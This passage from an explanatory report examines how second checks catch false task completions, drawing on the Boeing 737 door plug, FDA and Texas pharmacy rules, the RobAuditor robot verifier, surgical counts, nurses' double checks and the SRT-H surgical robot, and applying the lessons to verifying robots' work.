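The second check on the 737 depended on a record. That dependence carries over to robots, because a robot can also disturb something outside its assigned task. Much of the NTSB's criticism doesn't carry over directly, because humans did and checked all the work, and the criticism concerns problems such as poor on-the-job training and the loss of experienced workers.

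Suppose a plant sends a robot to replace a temperature sensor on an empty pressure vessel. The robot can't reach the sensor, so it unbolts an inspection cover and works through the opening. It then pushes the cover back into place without refitting the bolts, perhaps because its controller treated the cover only as an obstacle. The robot correctly reports that it has replaced the sensor, and a second verifier that checks only the sensor would agree. When operators pressurise the vessel, the cover could fly off.

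| Trigger for the second check | Door plug | Vessel cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of planned task | No, the job was replacing rivets | No, the job is replacing a sensor | Misses unplanned steps |
| Logged action | No, nobody created the record | Only if the software recognises the opening | Entries can be missing or mislabelled |
| Sensed change of state | Yes, if the plug had a suitable sensor | Yes, if the cover has one | The sensor may be absent or broken |

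Logging should work better for robots than it did for Boeing's mechanics. A controller can record every joint movement automatically, so nobody has to remember to create an entry, and the plant could find out later which robot opened the cover. But software has to recognise from those movements that turning these particular bolts opens a pressure vessel. And if the robot asks a technician to take the cover off, the opening may not appear in the robot's log.

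A sensor on the cover would detect an opening no matter who opened it, but its signal has to stay on until a second verifier clears it, much as a robot cell stays stopped until someone outside presses reset. A simple switch would go back to "closed" as soon as the robot pushed the cover into its seat, just as the 737 plug looked closed without its bolts. The signal should also block the next dangerous step, in this case pressurising the vessel. The sign-off on the 737 came after the cabin panels had gone on, when an inspector couldn't have seen the bolt positions without removing the panels.

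The second verifier then has to examine the cover itself. The inspector on the 737 relied on other people's signatures, which showed nothing about the bolts. A list of completed steps would be a poor input for an AI verifier for the same reason. A photograph helps only if it shows all the bolts and the verifier knows to look for them.

The ban on inspecting one's own work is harder to apply to robots, because a second robot with the same software is a different machine but may well make the same mistake. US rules for twin-engine planes on long routes far from suitable airports address a similar problem. Under these rules, published in the eCFR, an airline normally may not work on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit if an error could make that system fail. If this is unavoidable, the airline must use different technicians or have a second qualified person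 directly supervise the one who does both jobs. In either case, a qualified person must also test the work on the ground. By analogy, two robots with the same software should count as one technician, and a leak test of the vessel would be a better second check than a review by another copy of the robot's model.

### The case against long lists

A plant could require a second check on every task instead of relying on triggers. The main objections are that work would have to wait for inspectors, and that inspectors with too many tasks to check may sign without looking.

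An inspector who needs 15 minutes for each inspection can do 32 in an eight-hour shift. If the list of jobs that need inspection grows and a shift now brings 48, either 16 jobs wait for the next shift or the inspector has only ten minutes for each.

The Boeing case fits the idea that waiting tempts people to take shortcuts. The factory first requested the rivet repair on 1 September, and staff escalated the problem to higher managers twice. On 17 September, a supervisor decided that the work would have to wait for the door team. Boeing's head of quality testified that, once the repair was done, the correct options were to keep a member of the door team late or wait until the next day to close the plug. Someone closed it without doing either. However, the NTSB couldn't establish who closed the plug or whether harmful pressure existed on the production line, and most of the workers who mentioned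 pressure in interviews didn't consider it undue.

The evidence on routine signing is also limited. Boeing's review found that the inspector had signed the final step without repeating the inspections in the plan, contrary to her training. This is a single case, and nothing shows that a long list caused it. The UK CAA's *AMC 145.A.48(c) Performance of maintenance*, guidance that applied until July 2024, addressed a related risk by calling for each task to be signed off only after completion. If one signature covered several tasks, the critical steps still had to be clearly identifiable.

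There is stronger evidence that complicated rules about what needs a check cause trouble. Boeing's instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long and had more exceptions than directions on when a record was necessary. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. One executive said that when people didn't follow the instruction, the company had tried to clarify it or add information, and it had become more and more complex. The NTSB concluded that the instruction wasn't clear or concise enough for workers to use consistently. It also argued that people who find a procedure cumbersome tend to choose whatever takes the least effort.

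Software could work through 50 pages of rules, but people would still have to write the exceptions, and each one could let a dangerous step through without a check. A physical trigger avoids most of this problem, and it can require few inspections if the event is rare. From 2022 until the accident aircraft was in production in September 2023, Boeing's Renton factory recorded opened plugs on six aircraft, while it was building at least about 30 a month. Going by those records, a trigger on the plug would have called an inspector to roughly one aircraft in a hundred.

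## Drug manufacturing and dispensing: when a machine replaces one of two people

US law requires two people for some steps in making a drug, one to do the work and one to verify it. When factories began to automate those steps, the regulator had to decide whether a machine could replace one or both of those people. Pharmacies later faced a similar decision about robots that fill prescriptions.

### One person adds, another verifies

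A drug factory weighs the components of a batch, such as the active ingredient and the fillers, and adds them to a mixer. The federal regulations in the eCFR require a second person to examine each container of weighed material and check that the quality control unit released it, that the weight matches the batch record and that the container carries the right identification. The regulations then require each component to be "added to the batch by one person and verified by a second person".

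A false completion here can easily be high-risk in the sense defined for robot cells, because a white powder is hard to see once it is mixed with other white powders, and the factory then ships the tablets. *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008), in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained a change to these rules, records one commenter's warning that an error in adding materials would be hard to detect and might be discovered only after the drug had gone out to patients.

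If automated equipment adds the components, the factory needs only one person, who verifies the addition. eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* also lets automated equipment replace one of the two people for weighing, calculating the batch's yield, cleaning major equipment and recording significant production steps, if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The factory must also calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme, and check the computer's input and output data. How closely it checks the data depends on how complex and reliable the system is.

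So a machine may replace the person who does the work, but not the person who checks it.

| Who adds the component | Who verifies it | Enough under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A second person | Yes |
| A machine | A person | Yes |
| A person | A machine | No |
| A machine | A machine | No |

The rules for labels are looser. A factory that uses cut labels can have two people inspect every hand-applied label, one after the other, or it can replace both people with electronic equipment that examines every label. Someone must still look at a representative sample of the finished packages. The rules may be looser because a label stays visible, so a later check can still find a wrong one.

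### Why the FDA kept one person

The FDA had accepted automated equipment in place of the first person since 1978. The 2008 amendment wrote this into the regulations because companies kept asking how the two-person rule applied to computer-controlled production. Several commenters wanted the agency to drop the requirement for the second person too.

A commenter argued that validated software is itself an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person looking on. Validating a process means showing, with documented tests, that it consistently gives the intended result. The FDA agreed that validation is important, but said that confirming a machine's validated status can't replace checking its actual performance. It also repeated its view from 1995 that computers malfunction, that a malfunction could put an adulterated drug on the market, and that "no automated system exists that can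 completely substitute for human oversight and supervision".

The distinction between a machine that has passed its tests and one that did today's job properly is sound and applies equally to robots. But the agency's reply cites no error rates for people or machines, so it doesn't answer the claim that the person is less reliable than the machine.

Another commenter described a worker who tips an ingredient into the mixer while an automated system scans the bar codes to make sure it is the right one. The FDA acknowledged that such a system might be possible but refused to let it count as the second check, because a factory could then rely solely on equipment to verify human work. This refusal is harder to defend, because a scanner doesn't get tired and makes very different mistakes from a worker, so its check is largely independent. But a scanner that reads the bar code on a sack can't detect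 whether the worker emptied the whole sack.

The check the FDA kept can be fairly light. Some biotech processes add components continuously over long periods, and the agency didn't expect anyone to witness each addition, as long as people had a suitable system for overseeing the equipment. The draft wording had required a person to verify that the equipment performed operations "accurately", but the agency changed it because some companies took this to mean repeating every calculation by hand. The person who checks may be the machine's operator, but must be trained to do it.

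The hardest case came from a commenter with a fully automated line for liquids. The operator can't see how much of each component has gone in and can only read what the equipment displays. Verification would then mean confirming that the process finished without errors or alarms. The FDA replied that a person was still needed to ensure that the equipment had performed properly, but it didn't explain how that person could tell whether it had.

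Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a worker makes one bad addition in 1,000 and a second person misses one error in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one bad addition in 10,000 gets through. A machine that makes one bad addition in 10,000 does equally well with no check at all. If a person then checks the machine against something independent, such as the change in weight of the supply tank, and again misses one error in ten, only one bad addition in 100,000 gets through. But if the person reads the machine's own display, and the display is wrong whenever the machine is, the rate stays at one in 10,000. (The miss rate is invented, but researchers have studied real ones in nurses' double checks.)

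### When a pharmacy robot can skip the pharmacist

In Texas, a pharmacist must perform a final check of every prescription before the patient receives it. Usually this means looking at the finished product. For robots that fill prescriptions, the rules of the Texas State Board of Pharmacy (2023) also accept an alternative in which no pharmacist looks at the finished product. The main conditions are:

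- A pharmacist verifies that staff have loaded the right bulk drugs into the machine. For manufacturers' ready-to-dispense packages, or packages that a pharmacist has already verified, an electronic check is enough.
- A pharmacist checks the data entry of each original or new prescription.
- An electronic process verifies that the right label is on the right container for the right patient.
- The process is fully automated from the moment the pharmacist releases the prescription until it is labelled and ready to deliver.
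- The pharmacy has tested the machine's accuracy beforehand and tests it again at least every month, and whenever anyone upgrades or changes the system.

If a pharmacist looks at every finished prescription, a yearly test is enough unless the system changes. The machine must also record which pharmacist was responsible for each check. The Texas State Board of Pharmacy has amended this section of its rules since the 2023 text, most recently with effect from 1 March 2026, according to its *Recent Adopted Rule Changes*.

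The alternative has the pharmacist check order entry and machine loading, the two steps where people can still introduce an error. The automated path must be unbroken because, if a technician carried bottles from the filling machine to the labelling machine, two bottles could be swapped after the pharmacist's last check.

Loading errors are the main weakness of this arrangement, because one error can affect many prescriptions. A container of 3,000 tablets fills 100 prescriptions of 30, so if the pharmacist misses a wrong drug at loading, up to 100 patients could receive it. A pharmacist who checked each finished bottle would have 100 chances to notice the error, although someone who has overlooked the same tablet twenty times may well overlook it again.

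Texas also allows the arrangement that the FDA refused, in which a machine checks a person. NACDS (2018), the trade association of US chain drug stores, reported that the board voted on 1 May that year to let automated checking devices meet the requirement for a final check. A technician can fill the bottle, and the device then verifies the drug, the package and the label. A pharmacist must still check each original or new order and remains responsible for the final check. A technician can't override an error that the device finds, and a pharmacist must review and correct it. The pharmacy must test the device before using it and at least monthly after that.

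The two regulators may simply have different habits, but the stakes also differ, since a bad batch can harm thousands of patients and a wrongly filled bottle harms one.

### What a clean sample proves

The Texas rules require accuracy tests but don't set a sample size or a maximum error rate. A pharmacy could presumably test 50 prescriptions, find no errors and consider the machine accurate.

If the machine's true error rate is p, the chance that one prescription is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A machine that makes one error in 1,000 would pass 3,000 checks without an error only about 5% of the time, and a worse machine would do so even less often. So 3,000 checks without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n checks without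 an error give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Checks without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single error in 3,000 checks raises the limit to about 1 in 630. Bringing it back below 1 in 1,000 takes a total of roughly 4,750 checks with no second error.

The calculation assumes that the sample resembles the ordinary work. A pharmacy that tests its robot only on large white tablets learns little about small ones that stick together. The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample catches every error. If the checker misses 30% of errors, 3,000 checks that find no errors only put the error rate below about 1 in 700.

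A clean sample also applies only to the system that produced it. After a software update, the machine may count or read labels differently, and the old checks can't show whether it does, so the tally of error-free checks has to start again from zero. The same applies to a new gripper or a new product. Someone who knows that an update changed only the colour of a menu can reasonably keep relying on the old results, but the sample alone doesn't justify that confidence. The Texas rule requires a new test after any upgrade or change to the system, which avoids arguments about which changes matter, though it is less clear whether loading a new kind of tablet counts as a change.

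This is a serious problem for robots with learned controllers, because developers may update them often. If a plant checks 100 tasks a week and installs a new version every two weeks, it never has more than 200 clean checks for the version in use. With so few checks, it cannot show that the error rate is below about 1.5%, however good the robot is.

Faults can also appear without any update, for example when a part wears out, which is a reason to test every month. Suppose a worn part suddenly makes 1% of prescriptions wrong. A monthly test of 100 prescriptions would have a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and a test of 300 would have a 95% chance. Even then, the fault may have gone unnoticed for most of a month.

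Checking a sample therefore tests how reliable the machine is in general, while the person the FDA still requires is supposed to check its work on this batch. A sample can justify dropping the individual check where an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable, but it can't realistically do so for the gas line. To show that fewer than one in a million of the valves the robot closes is loose, the plant would need three million checks that found no loose valve, which would take 82 years at 100 a day.

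### RobAuditor: several verifiers and a record

A robot could also have its own automatic verifiers that check every step. *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed for TraceBot, an EU-funded project to have robots carry out sterility tests in medical laboratories. In these tests, the laboratory typically filters a product and then checks whether microbes grow from what the filter caught. The robot has to handle soft tubes, thin needles and transparent canisters.

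A false completion here could be dangerous and hard to notice. If a tube came loose and no product reached the filter, nothing would grow, and a contaminated product could look sterile.

RobAuditor runs alongside the robot's control program. The robot sends it records of its movements, sensor readings and actions, and RobAuditor combines them into a structured account of what happened. When the control program or a person requests a check that an action succeeded, RobAuditor selects the verifiers that suit the action, the object, the gripper and the available sensors. For example, it would not use a verifier for cylindrical glass bottles to check whether the robot is holding a needle.

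The verifiers rely on different kinds of evidence:

- Touch sensors show whether and when the gripper made contact.
- Joint positions show, for example, whether the fingers closed all the way, which would mean they are holding nothing.
- Vision compares the camera image with a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look. One method estimates the position of transparent objects, which depth cameras often can't see.
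- Simulation repeats the action in a virtual copy of the laboratory and looks for collisions or excessive forces. The robot's record may show a needle going into a bottle cap, while the simulation shows that the force would have broken it.

Other verifiers analyze sound or apply written rules, such as the rule that the robot can't grasp a bottle that is lying down. Each verifier returns a yes-or-no decision, a confidence between 0 and 1, an explanation and, if needed, a recovery plan.

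This variety should make the verifiers somewhat independent, since a smeared lens doesn't affect a touch sensor. The simulation is less independent than it looks, because it uses the robot's own records. If a joint sensor is wrong, the simulated arm will probably be in the wrong place too.

RobAuditor can also produce an audit trail that records what the robot did, when, with which objects, how each step went and why. The trail comes as a PDF for people and a data file for machines. The raw evidence is the most valuable part for a human reviewer. Kenghagho and colleagues mention an image that the robot's camera took just after the robot put a canister into a tray. A reviewer can use such an image to judge whether the canister is in place, whatever the verifiers concluded. An entry that reads "success, confidence 0.93" only repeats the system's own result, as does the display on the automated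 liquid line.

US law would probably require a human review of this kind. For laboratory tests, a second person must review the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. In 2008 the FDA declined to relax this requirement for automated laboratory equipment. It reasoned that one person typically starts the test and makes sure the equipment works properly, while a second reviews the records.

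The trail still depends partly on what the robot reports. Kenghagho and colleagues planned a mode in which RobAuditor would work out the robot's actions purely from its movements and sensor data, but had not yet integrated it. An action the robot doesn't report, such as pushing a tube aside on the way to a bottle, could therefore be missing from the record, much as nobody recorded the opening of the 737's door plug.

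RobAuditor does not keep a task open until the result has been verified. The control program sets when each check runs, which can be after the whole job is over. Delaying the check saves computing time during the work, but for a high-risk task the plant would have to add a rule that no result is accepted until the verdict is in. RobAuditor also reuses stored verdicts by default. If a canister passes the check and somebody then bumps the table, the next query could return the old verdict.

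### When RobAuditor calls a human

If a check fails, RobAuditor proposes a recovery plan that uses one or more of five strategies. The robot can repeat the failed action, go back several steps, bring in a new object (such as a replacement for a broken bottle), add a new action, or call for human intervention. The last is meant for situations the robot can't get out of by itself.

When several plans are available, RobAuditor chooses among them at random, with some more likely than others. This stops the robot from repeating the same failed recovery forever. Plans that call a human or stop the robot can be added to the pool with a low probability. At 5% per attempt, the robot would have a 60% chance of failing ten recoveries without calling anyone. A rule such as "call a human after the second failure" would be more predictable.

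The human call also doesn't prevent false completions, because RobAuditor calls a person only after a check fails. If the verifiers accept a canister that isn't properly in place, nobody is called, and RobAuditor doesn't require human sign-off for results that pass.

### Multiplying confidences

A sterility test has many steps, and RobAuditor merges their results into one verdict. It multiplies together the confidence for each step that passed and one minus the confidence for each step that failed, so a failure reported with a confidence of 0.9 counts as 0.1. If the product is above 0.5, the whole task passes.

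If six steps each pass with a confidence of 0.9, the product is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and the task passes. A seventh step with the same confidence lowers the product to 0.48, and the task fails even though every verifier marked its step as successful.

Multiplying the confidences is correct if each one is the true probability that its step succeeded and the steps succeed or fail independently. If the steps are related, the probability that all of them succeeded can be much higher or somewhat lower than the product.

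| Steps, each 90% likely to have succeeded | RobAuditor's product | Verdict | Possible range if steps may be related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | Pass | 0.70–0.90 |
| 6 | 0.53 | Pass | 0.40–0.90 |
| 7 | 0.48 | Fail | 0.30–0.90 |

The top of the range applies if a single fault would make every step fail. For example, if the only possible fault is a camera out of position, and there is a 10% chance of that, then there is a 90% chance that all seven steps succeeded, and the rejection is probably a false alarm. The bottom of the range applies if at most one step can fail in any given run. The seven 10% risks then add up to a 70% chance that a step failed, which leaves a 30% chance that all seven succeeded.

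The result also depends on how many steps the software divides the work into. If it records an insertion as one step with a confidence of 0.9, the factor is 0.9. If it records the same movements as three steps (reaching, aligning and pushing), each at 0.9, the factor is 0.73.

A limit of 0.5 is too low for a sterility test. The six-step task passes even though, by RobAuditor's calculation, there is a 47% chance that something went wrong. That limit makes sense only if a false completion is no worse than a false alarm. With a stricter limit of 0.99, each of seven steps would need a confidence of nearly 0.999, and hardly any verifier could justify a number that precise without thousands of tests.

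Another problem is that the confidences come from the subjective judgement of the people who designed the verifiers and the knowledge base, as Kenghagho and colleagues acknowledge. To make the confidences less subjective, they estimated from past runs how often actions such as grasping and inserting succeed with different objects. Because they had very little data, they used a simple statistical model, the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur in a fixed period. Under this model, an average of 0.1 failures per run means about a 90% chance of a run without any.

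The paper reports estimated success probabilities above 0.90. The actions it models include verifying, but its estimates don't separate the two errors a verifier can make, accepting a failure and rejecting a success. It gives no measured error rate for any verifier. It states the rule for merging steps, but the rule for merging several verifiers on the same step is only in the project's code.

The evidence that the whole system works comes from one task, inserting a transparent canister into a tight hole in a drain tray. A person unexpectedly moved the canister, so the robot failed to grasp it. RobAuditor reported the failure in the audit trail and produced a recovery plan, which the robot followed to complete the insertion. The project also connected RobAuditor to three robot set-ups. This shows that it can be adapted, but doesn't measure how often it is right. To show with 95% confidence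 that its verifiers miss fewer than 1 failure in 100, the project would have to stage about 300 failures, and the verifiers would have to catch every one.

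## Hospital double checks: how much a second human catches

Hospitals have a second person check work every day, and researchers have measured how well this works. Operating teams count sponges and instruments to avoid leaving any inside the patient, and nurses check each other's medicines before giving them to patients. Both checks catch fewer errors than multiplying the two people's error rates would suggest, largely because the two seldom work independently.

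### The surgical count

A surgical sponge is a piece of cotton gauze that soaks up blood or holds tissue aside. *Bar-coding Surgical Sponges To Improve Safety* (Greenberg, Diaz-Flores and colleagues, 2008) describes the standard safeguard against leaving one inside a patient. Two members of the team count every item together as it enters the sterile area, and again at the end of the operation. If the totals match, the count is "correct". If they don't, the team searches for the missing item and takes an X-ray if it doesn't turn up.

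When a surgical team records a correct sponge count but has left a sponge inside the patient, it has made a false completion that is hard to notice. Gawande, Studdert and colleagues (2003), in *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery*, used a Massachusetts malpractice insurer's files to study 54 patients who had objects left inside them. In half of the cases, it took about three weeks or longer to find the object. Thirty-seven patients needed another operation, and one died.

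Staff had called the count correct in 30 of the 34 cases with a recorded count result, or 88%. Among comparison patients who had the same types of operation and no forgotten object, the figure was 92%, so a correct count barely distinguished the two groups.

Other data look similar. *Retained surgical sponges* (Steelman, Shaw and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 319 sponges that hospitals had reported to their accreditation body. *The Retained Surgical Sponge*, a review chapter, describes an older series of 67 malpractice claims. One referral hospital routinely X-rayed patients after operations in a body cavity, so it found objects that other hospitals might have missed for years.

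| Cases | Period | Count called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gawande and colleagues: 54 patients | 1985–2001 | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Hospital with routine X-rays: 34 patients | 2003–2006 | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Steelman and colleagues: 319 sponges | 2012–2017 | 199 of 247 (81%) |
| *The Retained Surgical Sponge*: 67 claims | Older series | 76%, leaving out vaginal operations |

X-rays at the referral hospital found 20 of its 34 objects, all after the count had been reported as correct. An X-ray doesn't depend on the count, so it can catch what two people counting together have missed. But imaging during the operation showed the object in only 12 of 18 patients who had one inside them.

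### What a correct count proves

These percentages leave out the objects that counting caught, so they don't show that counting misses most forgotten objects. Suppose surgeons leave 100 sponges behind, the count flags 77 of them, and the team removes all 77 before closing. The other 23 lead to malpractice claims, and the count is recorded as correct in all 23 cases. A study of those claims would find that the count was wrong 100% of the time, even though it caught 77 of the 100 sponges.

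A fair measure of the count also has to include the objects it caught. *Managing the prevention of retained surgical instruments* (Egorova, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2008) did this for 153,263 operations, about one in 7,000 of which involved a retained item. Mismatched final counts identified 77% of these items and prevented 54% from staying in the patient, so the team sometimes had the warning but didn't find the object in time. *Addressing the important error of missing surgical items in an operated patient* reports a similar figure. Of 120 cases where staff suspected a missing item while the patient was still in the operating room, 94 (78%) had an abnormal count. This may overstate how well counting works, since an abnormal count is itself a reason to suspect a missing item.

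Counting also correctly passed 99.2% of operations with nothing left behind, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.88. But retained items are so rare that only 1.6% of count mismatches involved one, or about 61 false alarms for each retained item detected.

Many of those false alarms are still useful. *The frequency and significance of discrepancies in the surgical count* (2008) reports that observers recorded 29 mismatches in 148 planned operations. In 59% of the mismatches an item had been misplaced, and most of the rest were paperwork errors. Even if a missing sponge is in the bin, staff can't rule out that it is in the patient until they find it.

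Egorova and colleagues found that a mismatch in the count added $932 to the cost of a heart bypass operation. If mismatches added as much to other operations, they would cost about $58,000 for each retained item the count identified. Gawande and colleagues report that compensation and legal costs averaged $52,581 per claim in an earlier period. Routine counting also took teams in the observed operations 8.6 minutes per patient, or roughly 1,000 hours for every 7,000 operations, although some of that time may overlap with the surgery.

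Counting, then, may well cost more money than it saves. The better argument for it is the harm that retained objects do to patients. STITCHES's *The burden of retained foreign objects after surgery* (2026) summarises a comparison of 288 patients who had a retained object with 28,800 similar patients who did not. Hospitals readmitted 26.0% of the first group and 7.5% of the second, though patients with a retained object were no more likely to die.

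Staff are also most likely to skip the count when it would help most. Gawande and colleagues found that emergency surgery raised the risk of a forgotten object about ninefold, and that staff were more likely to skip the count in an emergency. An unplanned change in the operation raised the risk about fourfold. In their data, nobody counted sponges after stitching vaginal tears from childbirth, a small procedure that accounted for 11 of the retained sponges. This gap may remain. LBC's *Mistakes that should never happen harm hundreds of NHS patients* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026, English hospitals left 32 vaginal swabs in patients, compared with 21 surgical swabs.

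### Bar codes and radio tags

Hospitals can pair the count with a more independent check. Greenberg and colleagues randomly assigned 300 planned operations to ordinary counting or to counting in which staff also scanned a unique bar code on each sponge. When sponges came out, one nurse counted them with the scanner and a second person's count was optional, so the scanner partly replaced one of the two people, as a machine may in drug manufacturing.

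The teams with scanners found 32 mismatches, and the teams without them found 13. Three sponges were inside patients, all in the scanner group, and staff removed them before the patients left the room. In one case, the scanner alerted a technologist who had begun to count three sponges a second time, which could have hidden three missing sponges.

The trial was too small to show whether scanning reduces the number of sponges left in patients. At a rate of one in 7,000 operations, ordinary practice would leave about 0.04 sponges in 300 operations, and nobody had found one in either group after 60 days. The scanner group may also have misplaced more sponges by chance, and the maker of the system funded the research. Scanning raised the time spent on sponge counts from 2.4 to 5.3 minutes, and teams gave it up in five operations. The staff's confidence didn't reflect how well they were checking,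 since both groups were 97% or 98% sure that they had left nothing behind.

Radio-frequency detection is more independent because it doesn't involve counting. Each sponge contains a chip, which staff detect by passing a wand over the patient or using a mat under the body. Steelman and colleagues cite a trial in which the technology resolved 35 miscounts and no sponge was left in a patient in 18 months. They estimate that correct use could have prevented up to 97% of the 319 cases they reviewed.

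That estimate assumes that people use the detector and act on it. Hospitals used a detector in nine of the 319 cases, and it found the sponge in eight. The ninth sponge was a piece of gauze without a chip, which the detector could not have found. The count had been correct in six of the eight cases. But staff often scanned only after closing the incision, and in one case with a correct count, the team ignored the alarm. In five other cases a detector was available but nobody used it. An independent check is of little use if the team can mark the task complete without its result.

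National figures don't show whether the technology has helped. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists 119 retained objects in 2024, 40 of them sponges, up from 105 objects in 2020. Because hospitals report voluntarily, the Joint Commission warns against reading a trend into the numbers.

### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. Suppose one nurse draws up a dose, shows a colleague the syringe and says, "Five millilitres, as on the chart, all right?" The colleague nods and signs. Researchers call this a primed check, because the colleague knows what to expect. In an independent check, the colleague reads the original order and works out the dose before comparing it with the syringe.

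A direct observational study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021) distinguished independent checks from primed ones. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a later review, reports that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were primed, and primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

A hospital that audited signatures would have seen excellent compliance. The result is evidence against primed checks, but there were too few independent checks to learn much about them.

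The same problem affects the wider literature. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking. Most of the comparative studies hadn't defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it. A 2012 review had also been unable to support or refute double checking.

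Nurses have understandable reasons for doing primed checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that the wards had too few people and too little time for independent checks. Two nurses had to sign, and a primed check met that requirement. Some nurses also thought a second check was unnecessary for familiar drugs. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but if the dose was wrong on Wednesday, a nurse who reasons this way will approve it again every day.

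Many checks are also incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. The most common item was checking the dose, which fewer than half of the staff did.

### Why two checkers are not two chances

Two people's miss rates, like those of a robot's two verifiers, can be multiplied only if their errors are unrelated. Two nurses who read the same smudged label will probably both misread it.

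Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability (1983) gave nuclear power engineers a way to allow for this, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Let N be the chance that the second person would miss an error when working alone. THERP uses N to calculate the chance that this person misses an error the first person has already missed, at five levels of dependence between the two people.

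| Dependence on the first person | Chance of missing it too | If N = 0.1 | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the formulas, low dependence means that the second person goes along with the first in one case out of 20 and misses the error at the usual rate N in the other 19. With high dependence, the second person goes along half the time.

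If dependence is high, even a checker who would never miss an error alone still passes half of the first person's errors. Training that cuts N from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the miss rate only from 55% to about 50%. Reducing dependence from high to low, with the original checker, lowers it to 14.5%. A hospital that can afford only one improvement should therefore usually separate the two people.

The fractions are expert judgements, not measurements, and an analyst also has to judge which level fits a given check. Westbrook's primed checks look like high dependence or worse. In the example of 1,000 robot tasks, high dependence would leave almost ten false completions, compared with 4.5 when errors were independent.

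THERP also treats the first person's error rate as fixed, but that rate may rise once people know that someone will check their work. Suppose a nurse working alone makes one error in 100, but becomes less careful when a colleague will check the work and makes three. If the colleague misses 55% of them, 1.65 errors in 100 reach the patient, which is worse than having no second nurse.

### What makes human checks weak

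*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), an Institution of Chemical Engineers conference paper, describes what raises dependence in industry. Its evidence includes a safety review for a British nuclear operator, where a large share of human failures involved checks and two-person checks had become a superficial routine.

A second checker who knows the first answer can repeat the first checker's mistake, since people who expect to see a closed valve tend to see one. Sharing the same view can have the same effect. In one example, two operators must confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. In one pair, each operator does the full check separately, at a different time. In the other, one operator checks while the second watches, though both pairs would presumably sign the same form.

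People hesitate to challenge a superior, and under time pressure they rush the check or skip it. Either person may also assume the other will catch any mistake.

Some of these causes don't affect machines, but others have close equivalents. Fear of a senior engineer doesn't affect an AI verifier, but the verifier may use the same camera as the robot or receive a summary that begins by stating that the valve is closed. All of these causes can affect a human who confirms a robot's work. Someone who gets a green "task complete" message with a "confirm" button is in much the same position as the nurse who is shown the syringe.

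Watson and Sides recommend separating the two people by time and distance when a check needs to be independent, and giving them different sources of information. The checker should also know which failure the check is meant to catch. For example, a person asked to confirm that a valve job is "done" might check that the robot has left, but someone asked to check whether the valve is still slightly open will probably put a hand on it.

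### The case for keeping them

Most doubts about double checks concern how people carry them out. Independent checks may work well, but research has hardly tested them. Some results are more encouraging. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, which summarises the Koyama review, found in its own data that double checking reduced the risk of an omitted dose by 30%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one study of prescriptions, but a missing dose is the kind of error a second person can easily see.

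Watson and Sides found no evidence on how effective the nuclear industry's checking methods were, but they don't want to abolish them. They argue that better design can make human checks more reliable, while replacing them with increasingly complex equipment could introduce new kinds of error. They also advise relying on a person only after ruling out an engineered safeguard. For the gas line, that means considering a pressure test before considering a check by a second person.

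The evidence is less clear on whether to check everything or only the dangerous items. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked all drugs. The extra checking probably doesn't explain this difference, because units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. Units that check only high-risk drugs may instead treat sicker babies or record their errors more honestly.

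### A robot that clips and cuts

The surgical count takes place near the end of an operation, after the main work is over, but a robot that operates on its own also needs checks much earlier.

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested such a robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Kim and colleagues describe the system in *SRT-H*, published in Science Robotics. The robot performed the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon closes the duct and artery leading to the organ with clips, then cuts them. The researchers divided this part into 17 steps, and the robot completed all eight procedures without a human taking control.

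SRT-H consists of two AI models trained on human demonstrations. The upper model processes camera images and gives a short instruction in ordinary language, such as to place a clip on the duct. The lower model turns the instruction into movements. If the arm is badly placed, the upper model can instead give a correction, such as to move a little to the left. It gave about six corrections per procedure on average.

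A step is finished when the upper model moves on to the next instruction. The same model therefore plans the work and checks whether the last step succeeded, with no outside confirmation required, which this report calls a self-check. The corrections show that the upper model can detect a poor position and recover from it, which the controllers that carried on without the cup often failed to do. We can't tell from these corrections how many errors it would miss.

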